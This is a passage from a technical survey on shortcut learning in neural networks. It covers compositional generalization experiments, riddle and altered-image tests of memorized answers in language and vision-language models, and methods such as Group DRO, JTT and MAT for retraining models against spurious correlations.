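Chang, Park and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. In their main experiments, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch on a task of this form with 50 symbols. They filled in the answers to both steps at random, so the model had no other regularities to use. They restricted each step to the 70% of its entries marked for training, which left about 61,000 possible combinations.

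With 5,000 training examples, every test combination of familiar steps was already within coverage at $k=1$, but in practice the model needed more evidence. When it trained on 10,000 examples, it learned test questions with many shared contexts much sooner than those with few, which still lagged after very long training. At about 20,000 examples, a third of the total, the model went abruptly from failing on the test combinations to getting them all right.

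Accuracy on questions outside the coverage stayed at about 2%, the same as guessing. Those questions used at least one step that never occurred in training, and because the entries were random, no learner could have worked them out. The result confirms that the researchers had removed all other sources of information. The differences within the coverage are better evidence about transformers, because every answer there could be inferred from the data.

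Chang and colleagues also prove how much data a learner of this kind needs. For $n$ symbols, the number of examples grows roughly as

$$n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}.$$

The number of examples required grows as a power of the number of symbols, with an exponent of 2 for $k=1$ and 2.25 for $k=2$. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as many examples. The measured exponent stayed the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, although a larger model might still need fewer examples for a given number of symbols.

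Training the model to write out the intermediate result reduced the growth, with the exponent falling from 2.58 to 1.76 for a three-step task. But writing out the intermediate result did not fully solve the problem when one part of the input affected the answer in two ways. If the answer in the example had to state the relationship as well as the employer, "Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" would give different answers even though both are Carol, so the model could no longer swap them. It could only swap fragments with the same relationship, such as the mothers of two sisters. On a task with this structure, GPT-2 did not reach full accuracy under the standard training even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data it reached 96%, but it still had no shared internal representation for fragments that led to the same intermediate result.

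For a transformer that relies on such swaps, the principle predicts success on new inputs whose fragments have appeared in several of the same contexts as fragments they can be swapped with. It predicts trouble with rare combinations, even those from the training distribution. It does not limit what a model can do on tasks with other regularities. A model that has learned that the order of two factors doesn't matter can answer 36 × 47 from 47 × 36, and one that reuses the same operation at every step can apply what it learned in one position to another. Multiplication has both regularities, so a failure at multiplication means that the model didn't use them enough, not that the data ruled out success.

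### New sequences with familiar results

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that many tests of new combinations are too easy. Their tasks apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking the most frequent letter and then sorting. If one order is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test sequence is new but computes a function the model was already trained on. The model can then answer correctly by treating the two sequences as the same task, without carrying out the steps.

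Researchers trained small transformers to give only the final result of applying a sequence of functions. When the functions were six random letter substitutions, no two sequences had the same overall effect, and the models scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six. The researchers then padded the sequences with a function that does nothing. Many test sequences now differed from a training sequence only in the position of that function, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

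With six more varied functions, such as sorting and keeping only the vowels, accuracy was 4% when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence and 70% when all of them were. These figures depend on a very loose definition of equivalence, under which the outputs of two sequences need to match on only 1% of 1,000 random strings. When the researchers required a 95% match instead, the models scored 84% even when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, because many partial matches remained. A tester who removes only exact duplicates could therefore mistake high accuracy that comes from partial matches for compositional generalization.

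Models trained to write out every intermediate result did much better. They were nearly perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on, even with the random substitutions. Their accuracy fell when the test sequences were much longer or shorter, or when functions appeared in positions they had rarely occupied in training. Tests of step-by-step models must therefore control where each part occurs as well as which parts occur together.

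Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a larger pretrained model, to predict the output of real programs. It improved substantially on new programs if the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job, but only slightly if it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model wasn't just associating names with outputs. The programs also differed in structure and the libraries they used, and the researchers don't claim that having equivalent programs in the fine-tuning data explains the whole gap.

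## Testing large pretrained models when the training data is unknown

Most developers of large commercial models keep their training data private, so outsiders can't list the combinations missing from it. A tester can instead start from an item that almost certainly appears in the data many times, such as a famous riddle, and change one detail so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. A model that works out its answers should do well on both versions, while one that retrieves a stored answer will do well only on the original.

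The original item and its variant form a matched pair. They share a topic and almost all their wording, so neither topic nor wording can explain a large difference in accuracy. In shortcut-learning terms, the original is an aligned example, the variant is a conflicting one, and the item's familiar look is the spurious feature.

Variants can still be harder for other reasons, so the kind of mistake matters as well as the score. A model that gives scattered wrong counts for an altered picture may just be bad at counting. But if a model keeps giving the original picture's count, it is probably drawing on what it already knows. The tester can also check for recall directly, for instance by seeing whether the model can recite the original.

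### Counterfactual tasks and GSM-Symbolic

Early tests of this kind changed the rules of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave language models tasks such as adding in base 9, where 38 + 25 is 64 instead of 63. A column in base 9 carries when it reaches nine, so 8 + 5 leaves 4 and carries 1. The models did consistently worse under the changed rules but didn't fail completely. People would also find base 9 harder from lack of practice, so a drop doesn't prove that a model had memorized its base-10 sums.

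*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned grade-school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates with replaceable names and numbers, so the details could change while the rules for solving each problem stayed the same. Scores tended to fall when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the problem included a remark that looked relevant but had no effect on the answer. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

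### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and made each one easier by changing a few words to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is the horse's name. In the variant he rides out on Monday, so the solver only has to count the days. Another original asks which is the largest, "circle, square, or triangle", and the answer is the triangle because it has the most letters. The variant's choices are a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle.

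Nine models each answered the 60 items ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. None of them ran in thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240.

The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the variants. A group of 100 people, who each answered six items on paper, scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the variants.

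As expected, the models looked for a trick, such as wordplay or an unusual name, where a plain reading was enough in 90.8% of their mistakes on the variants. The grading recorded only the type of reasoning, so this figure also includes tricks that the models made up on the spot. It is good evidence that the models treated the variants as riddles, but weaker evidence that they retrieved one particular answer.

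People answered most of the variants correctly, but their scores are not directly comparable with the models' scores. The researchers excluded eight trials because the participant already knew the riddle, so in the remaining trials people mostly had no memorized answer to override. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer from memory that Sunday was the horse. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles first and test them on the variants later.

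### Checking for recall

To test whether the models had memorized the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of the words of each original and asked them to continue it word for word. It was often unclear from the first 20% which riddle was meant, while after 60% the rest was mostly a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could supply without knowing the riddle. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real text and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim.

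| Model | Originals continued nearly verbatim | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on variants | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 |
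| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 |

The three models that recited the fewest riddles had smaller drops than all the others except Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comparison between models is weak evidence by itself, because there are only nine of them and a stronger model may be better at both reciting and solving.

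The more convincing analysis compares individual riddles and adjusts for overall differences in model ability and riddle difficulty. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the variant were 0.76 times as high. Starting from the average scores, that would raise accuracy on an original from 84.9% to about 89% and lower it on a variant from 50.7% to about 44%. If recall were only a sign of an able model or an easy riddle, higher recall should have accompanied higher accuracy on both.

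The effect is modest, though, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clear exception in the table. It recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still solved 86% of the variants, so memorizing a riddle doesn't force a model to give the stored answer. The check also misses some memorized riddles. Qwen3.5 recited only one riddle nearly verbatim but closely paraphrased many others, and a model could know a riddle's answer without knowing its exact words.

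Another way to test whether a model is using knowledge from its training is to remove a clue that it would otherwise need. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which give sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations and ask the solver to translate new ones. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is". Two questions depend on that word, so deleting the example should make them unanswerable unless the solver already knows some Pali. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example like this.

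Three leading models were told to abstain if the information was insufficient, but they rarely did. They often still gave the right translation, much as models answered questions about images they hadn't received. They may have memorized the published puzzles or already learned some of the language. They may also have inferred a missing word from related forms, which the method doesn't account for because it counts words separated by spaces and ignores shared stems and endings. Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to know which explanation is right.

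### Misprints and unclear wording

A model might notice the change in a riddle and take it for a mistake. A person given a famous riddle with one word wrong may reasonably answer the riddle the sender seems to have meant. Some of the variants are easy to read as mistakes. One begins "Hands she has but does hold, teeth she has but does bite", where "but" no longer makes sense. Another asks how a boat full of people can have more than a single person on board, a question few people would ask.

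Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that looking for a trick is sensible when nearly every text of this form contains one. They reply that the models are still not evaluating what the problem requires. That reply holds for a model that didn't notice the change, but not for one that noticed it and judged it to be a misprint. The one-sentence explanations may not be enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers could follow up by telling the models that the wording is intentional, or by asking them afterwards how the text differs from the well-known version.

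Unclear wording is a smaller problem. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per item, but found that some items had other valid answers. For example, the cowboy could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday and left the same morning. They accepted such answers in the main analysis, which raised people's accuracy on the originals from 36.7% to 50.5%. The models did worse on the variants under either rule.

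The division into inventive and literal answers is also imperfect, since the answer key classes the answers to five of the original riddles as literal. But a few unfair variants can't explain the 34-point gap, because each of the 30 variants contributes about 3.3 points to the average score. More than ten would have to be unfair, and the models would have to fail them every time.

The design lacks a third version, one that needs the same reasoning but doesn't resemble a famous riddle. For example, a postman could arrive in a village on Tuesday, stay one night and leave on Wednesday. If a model explained that correctly but still said the cowboy's horse was called Sunday, the most likely reason for the error would be the memorized riddle.

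### Animals with an extra leg

The same method works with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things and asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) to count the changed parts. All five had answered every question correctly on a set of unaltered images.

| Subject | Change | Mean accuracy on altered images |
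|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards | one row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Logos of car and shoe brands | altered stripes, circles or other elements | 6.13% |
| National flags | one star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | one piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |

For the animals, 94.14% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs. Across all the tasks, including one with optical illusions, 75.70% of answers matched the usual one. (That is a share of all the answers, not just the wrong ones.)

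The patterned grids show that a model can make this kind of mistake without having stored a fact. The researchers invented the grids, so the models couldn't have known them from training. Even so, 56% of the wrong answers gave the number that would have continued the surrounding pattern.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models' counting on 554 pairs of images, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears. The 16 models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. They averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of their errors on the altered images gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

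People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on the majority vote of 25 people per image. A typical person probably did somewhat worse, but the altered images can't have been much harder to read. The models chose from four options, which makes guessing easier than in Vo and colleagues' test. The options had little effect here, since the models still averaged 46.8% on altered images when they had to supply the number themselves. The two studies used different images, so the higher scores in the newer one don't show that models have improved.

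Removing a part misled the models more often than adding one. They gave the usual number for 64–67% of the images with something missing and 22–36% of those with something extra. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recognized the subject from the picture rather than from the question.

The models could have treated the extra ears as a flaw in the image, as they might treat a changed word as a misprint. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by telling the models that some images were digitally altered and instructing them to count only what was visible. Average accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%. The instruction removes most of the reason to correct the picture, so misunderstanding the task can explain only a small part of the errors.

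### Illusions that aren't there

Tomer Ullman's *The illusion-illusion* (2024), which inspired the riddle study, tested vision-language models on pictures that resemble classic illusions but contain none. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. According to Fascendini and colleagues, models shown similar figures whose lines really did differ in length still reported an illusion.

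Vo and colleagues ran a similar test with six illusions, each in its original form and in a modified form that reverses the correct answer. The five models averaged 50.9% over both forms, which looks like guessing on yes-or-no questions. But GPT-4.1 scored 92% on the originals and 5% on the modified versions. This means it gave the textbook answer to 92% of the originals and 95% of the modified versions, so the change had almost no effect on its answers. The same was true of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 43% on the originals and 66% on the modified versions.

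### Can the models see the difference?

The usual-number errors don't necessarily show that the models could have counted correctly but didn't. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would produce errors spread over many numbers, but four would be a reasonable guess for a model that couldn't make out a dog's legs.

Independent evidence suggests that models of this kind see poorly. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports on a benchmark in which the best model counted 3D blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, compared with 100% for people. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not decline in this way, presumably because the models could answer correctly by recalling the usual number.

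A hint in Vo and colleagues' leg-counting test helps to separate errors caused by habit from errors caused by poor counting. They showed two models a labelled example of a normal animal and one of an animal with an extra leg, and added that the animal being tested had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so it could often count the legs once it stopped relying on the usual number. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. It mostly switched to other wrong numbers, which revealed an inability to count the legs that its habit had hidden.

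The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The vision encoder converts the image into numbers for the language model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy, while the complete model scored 49.7% and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.1%, so information about the number of legs was available just before the model produced its answer.

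This is good evidence that the encoder wasn't the main problem, but it has two weaknesses. First, the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier might have learned a shortcut, detecting traces of the editing instead of legs. Second, the complete model was only 65.5% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, where there was no familiar answer to fall back on. Some of its trouble with animals must therefore be ordinary difficulty with counting.

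Alzahrani and colleagues tried to make 14 open models rely more on the image by increasing the weight the models gave to the parts they had to count. This raised accuracy on altered images by 3.3 points. They chose the best of 12 settings for each model, so this small gain is an upper estimate.

### Reasoning, image tools and newer models

Reasoning has helped on some of these tasks and hardly at all on others. In Vo and colleagues' original comparison, the three reasoning models all exceeded 26% on the chess and xiangqi boards, while the other two stayed below 10%. GPT-5, which they tested later, reached 84.7% on these boards but only 4.8% on the extra legs. (Its average of 30.7% is less certain. The reported score for game boards is identical to the one for grids, and it isn't a possible percentage of the 168 board questions.)

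In *CounterCount*, turning on thinking mode raised four open models' accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points. The study tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 only with reasoning off, so it can't show whether reasoning would have closed their gap.

Access to tools for cropping and enlarging images, which should help with small details, raised o4-mini's score only from 23.2% to 25.1%, but the model used them on just 30% of the questions. On those it scored 51.6%. The model chose when to use the tools, and those questions may have been easier, so making it use them every time wouldn't necessarily double its overall score.

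In October 2026, AnotherWrapper, a site that compares models, listed a much higher score on Vo and colleagues' test: 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro. If that score comes from the same questions and grading, most of the gap has closed for at least one model. But the site collects scores from other evaluations, and an average can hide a large difference between scores on chess boards and animal legs. Finding out what changed would require a breakdown by subject, along with the reasoning and tool settings.

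Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the clearest improvement on riddles. Its score drops by 10 points, compared with 47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the study reports no use of thinking mode for either. The benchmark is now public, so later models may have trained on the variants too. Anyone using this method on a new model should write new variants and keep them private.

### Similarity to a memorization leak

These failures resemble a memorization leak, because in both cases something stored for a familiar combination distorts the answer to a new one. But in the addition task, the answer was too small because the stored pair contributed nothing to a new sum. A model that outputs "Sunday" as the name of the cowboy's horse instead reproduces the whole stored answer where it doesn't belong, which is closer to what a shortcut does.

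Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory does allow stored answers to carry over when an input has three or more components. Suppose a kernel model has trained only on one four-part riddle, with equal salience for each part and each combination of parts, 15 in total. Changing one part leaves seven of these intact, so the model would still produce the old answer at 7/15, or 47%, of its original strength. Changing two parts would leave 20%, and changing three would leave 7%.

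Nobody has shown that large language models or vision-language models fail for this reason. These models learn their own representations, and the studies of riddles and altered images did not measure salience. Researchers could test this by changing the riddles in several steps and recording how often the old answer appears at each step. A gradual decline would fit the kernel account, though it could have other explanations. If the old answer persisted until the model no longer recognized the riddle and then vanished, retrieval of the whole item would be more likely.

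## Retraining a model against a known shortcut

Once a test has revealed a shortcut, the usual repair is to retrain the model so that examples that conflict with the shortcut have more influence. The methods differ mainly in how they find those examples. Some need a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training example. Others need group labels for only a small set of examples, or reportedly for none.

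### Group labels for all the training data

Balanced subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues did this with the celebrity photographs. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so the method keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of 4,795, and discards the other 95%. Half of the remaining birds on land are waterbirds, so the background no longer helps predict the label. A model that still relied on the background would have to memorize half of its training set.

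Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), from the 2019 paper in which Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, keeps all the images. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L_g$ for the average loss on group $g$. Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and increases it while the group's loss is high:

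$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

It then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The next table shows one update from equal weights of 0.25, using invented losses and a deliberately large $\eta$ of 0.5.

| Group | Training images | Share of images | Loss | $e^{0.5L}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
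| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 1.0 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 2.0 | 2.72 | 0.41 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.18 |

In this example, the waterbirds on land would contribute 12% of the total loss under ordinary training. The new weights raise their share to 72%, and each of those images counts about 160 times as much as an image of a landbird on land.

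The group weights can't stop a large network from memorizing the 56 images of waterbirds on land and keeping the shortcut, so Sagawa and colleagues combined Group DRO with strong weight decay and early stopping. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. With $C=1$, this adds 0.13 for waterbirds on land but only 0.02 for landbirds on land. The larger addition compensates for small groups' tendency to have a bigger gap between their loss on training images and their loss on new ones.

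Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed with their cow and camel example, needs a different kind of label. It requires data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals, and looks for a rule that is optimal in all of them at once. The practical version minimizes

$$\sum_e \left[R_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right],$$

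where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $f$ is the model's output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if scaling the output up or down slightly would not reduce the loss in any environment.

In the two-country example, the ground matches the animal in 80% of the first country's photographs and 90% of the second's. A model that uses the ground and is always 85% confident is too confident in the first country and not confident enough in the second, so the method penalizes it in both. If an animal's shape is equally reliable in both countries, a model that uses shape can avoid the penalty. The method depends on the correlation differing between environments. Waterbirds is a single pool of images, and dividing it at random would give environments with nearly the same correlation, so the penalty would have little effect.

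### Group labels for a small set

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), starts with a network trained in the usual way. The practitioner then retrains only the last layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from every group, preferably examples the network has not trained on.

This assumes the network has already learned the core feature. *HSFM* (2026), which also changes only the final part of the network, makes the same assumption. In the two-weight model of cows and camels, the weights were $(0.5, 0.5)$ after training on aligned photographs. Retraining them on equal numbers of photographs from all four groups would move them to $(1, 0)$. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results with a clean last layer support the assumption for pretrained image networks.

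The set can be fairly large and still be called small. According to Delzer and Bender, Kirichenko and colleagues used one a quarter the size of the original training set.

### No group labels in training

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a model's own mistakes in place of group labels. It trains a first model, collects the set $E$ of training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them:

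$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i + \sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\lambda$ is greater than 1. If the first model has learned only the shortcut, $E$ consists of the conflicting examples. With 950 aligned and 50 conflicting photographs, $\lambda=19$ would give both groups the same total weight.

In practice, the first model will also misclassify some aligned examples that are blurred or mislabelled. If it got 50 of those wrong, they would get the extra weight too, and the conflicting photographs would make up only 34% of the total instead of half. The first model also has to stop training before it memorizes the exceptions.

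Memorization-aware training (MAT), by Bayat and colleagues, avoids the second problem by using predictions on examples that a model has not trained on. Two networks each train on a random half of the data, in a way that encourages them to rely on shortcuts, and then predict the labels of the other half. MAT calibrates these predictions using how often each predicted label goes with each true one. The final model trains on the loss

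$$\ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x)+\log \bar p(x)),\,y\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for each class, $\bar p(x)$ is the calibrated prediction and softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

Suppose that $\bar p$ relies on the background and gives the background's usual class a probability of 0.9. For a waterbird on water, that class is the right answer, so the final model has little left to learn. For a waterbird on land, $\bar p$ gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1. To raise the combined prediction to 0.9, the final model's output for "waterbird" has to exceed its output for "landbird" by $2\ln 9 \approx 4.4$. Using the background to produce this difference would worsen predictions on the aligned examples, so training favors using the bird. At test time, the final model predicts from $f(x)$ alone.

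A third method, *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025), lets the network memorize but tries to confine the memorization to neurons that can later be switched off. All training examples share one set of neurons, and each example also gets a few from a second set, which is switched off at test time. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the second set on and 80% with it off. Both figures come from the same trained network, which is good evidence that what those neurons stored was harmful.

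### Scores on Waterbirds

The scores below come from a comparison by Bayat and colleagues, except those for the two subsets, which come from *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* by Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025). AFR resembles last-layer retraining but gives more weight to examples the first model predicts badly, so it needs no group labels for retraining. "Selection" means choosing settings or a stopping point on validation data.

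| Method | Group labels used for | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | selection | 97.3% | 72.6% | Bayat and colleagues |
| Ordinary training | nothing | 83.5% | 66.4% | Bayat and colleagues |
| Group DRO | training and selection | 90.2% | 86.5% | Bayat and colleagues |
| JTT | selection | 93.3% | 86.7% | Bayat and colleagues |
| AFR | selection | 94.2% | 90.4% | Bayat and colleagues |
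| MAT | selection | 90.4% | 88.1% | Bayat and colleagues |
| MAT | nothing | 90.4% | 88.1% | Bayat and colleagues |
| Random 40% of the data | – | – | 58.2% | Dharmasiri and colleagues |
| 40% of the data, groups as equal as possible | choosing the data | – | 83.3% | Dharmasiri and colleagues |

All the repairs improve the worst group by a wide margin, but the table doesn't show which is best. Bayat and colleagues copied the scores for JTT and AFR from the original papers, and the best methods differ by only a few points. Ordinary training has scored from 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiment to 72.6% here, so a method's gain depends heavily on the baseline.

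The "equal" subset was also far from balanced. Waterbirds has only 240 conflicting images, so they made up at most an eighth of the subset's roughly 1,900 images. Raising their share from 5% to about 12% was apparently enough to produce most of the gain.

### Gains under a common protocol

Delzer and Bender compared five methods under harder conditions. They used nine small image datasets, none of them Waterbirds, with shortcuts such as a watermark, a hospital's colour cast or the brightness of the background. In eight of the datasets, each minority group had only eight of the 800 training images and two of the 200 validation images. Every method started from the same ordinarily trained network.

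Besides Group DRO and DFR, they tested three methods from research on explaining a model's decisions. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal representation, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the model's answer changes. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has also changed. If it hasn't, for instance because only the watermark is different, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label.

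| Method | Average of the four groups' accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

These are averages over the nine datasets, and every method that needs group labels had correct ones. Among the older methods, Group DRO's gain holds up best. It improved the average of the four groups on every dataset, although by no more than one point on the two where gender was the shortcut for hair colour. DFR made the average worse on one dataset and barely changed it on three others. The study did not include JTT, IRM or MAT, so their gains still haven't been checked this way.

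The test conditions favored CFKD. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on a version of the data with equal groups, so it had information that the other methods lacked. Group DRO usually trains a network from scratch, but here it was used to correct one that already fitted most of its training data. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

Delzer and Bender's study doesn't establish how few group labels DFR needs. With eight images per group, or 32 in total, DFR changed the average accuracy of the four groups by between −1.2 and +7.9 points. With 93 per group, on a dataset of ovarian follicles, the average rose by 10.2 points, and worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%. But the follicle network also had more errors to correct. The study had no spare data, so DFR retrained on images that the network had already seen. In most of the 32-image cases, the network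 already classified every image correctly, which left almost no error to learn from, while on the follicles it started at 81.6%. Eight new images per group might therefore have worked better than eight old ones.

### Choosing which examples to keep

Someone without group labels could try to balance a dataset by keeping the examples that are difficult for an ordinary model, since many of them conflict with the shortcut. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this on ten datasets. One of their difficulty scores measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. On Waterbirds, training on the hardest 40% gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40% and 30.2% for the easiest 40%.

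On the celebrity photographs the order was reversed, with 38.3% for the hardest examples, 58.9% for a random selection and 79.0% for the easiest. The hardest subsets generally had a weaker link between label and shortcut, but this did not reliably improve the model on the worst group. Mislabelled and very unusual images also get high difficulty scores. In small subsets with equal numbers of examples from each group, choosing the hardest examples worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worked worse.

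*Mind the Tail* (2026) found the same on Waterbirds. Giving a random subset a larger share of conflicting images raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%. With the same group sizes, choosing the easiest images gave 64.0%, while choosing the hardest gave 52.2%, which cancelled the gain. Methods such as JTT may have this problem because they emphasize the examples that a first model gets wrong, which are the hard ones.

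### Shortcuts in the post-training of language models

Developers of language models usually adjust a pretrained model on examples of good answers, and those examples can contain shortcuts too. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three ways of doing this:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers word by word.
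- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on more varied questions. Each cell in the next table gives the three models' average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%.

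| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, good answers contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths, all correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a text, good answers contain a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions about a text, good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
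| Questions about a text, answers come from its last 70% | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a text, the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Writing with a vocabulary of three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

Two other writing tasks were so hard that most scores were close to zero. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in maths, and that SFT is more robust in questions about a text. But those differences are already present at 10%, so they mostly show which method suits which task. The change in score from 10% to 90% is a better measure of robustness, and it was smallest for DPO.

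Planting a word or a date made almost no difference to any method. An answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct, so the model could learn this pattern without losing accuracy. The large drops came when the pattern conflicted with answering the question, for example when every good answer was "no answer".

DPO's steadiness may mean only that it changed the models less. SFT went through the data three times with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO went through it once at 0.000003. On the questions about a text, DPO scored near 30% under almost every condition, as one would expect if the models had hardly changed. Comparing them with the original models would help settle this. The experiments also tested which methods pick up a shortcut, not which remove one that a model already has.

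### How a repair fails

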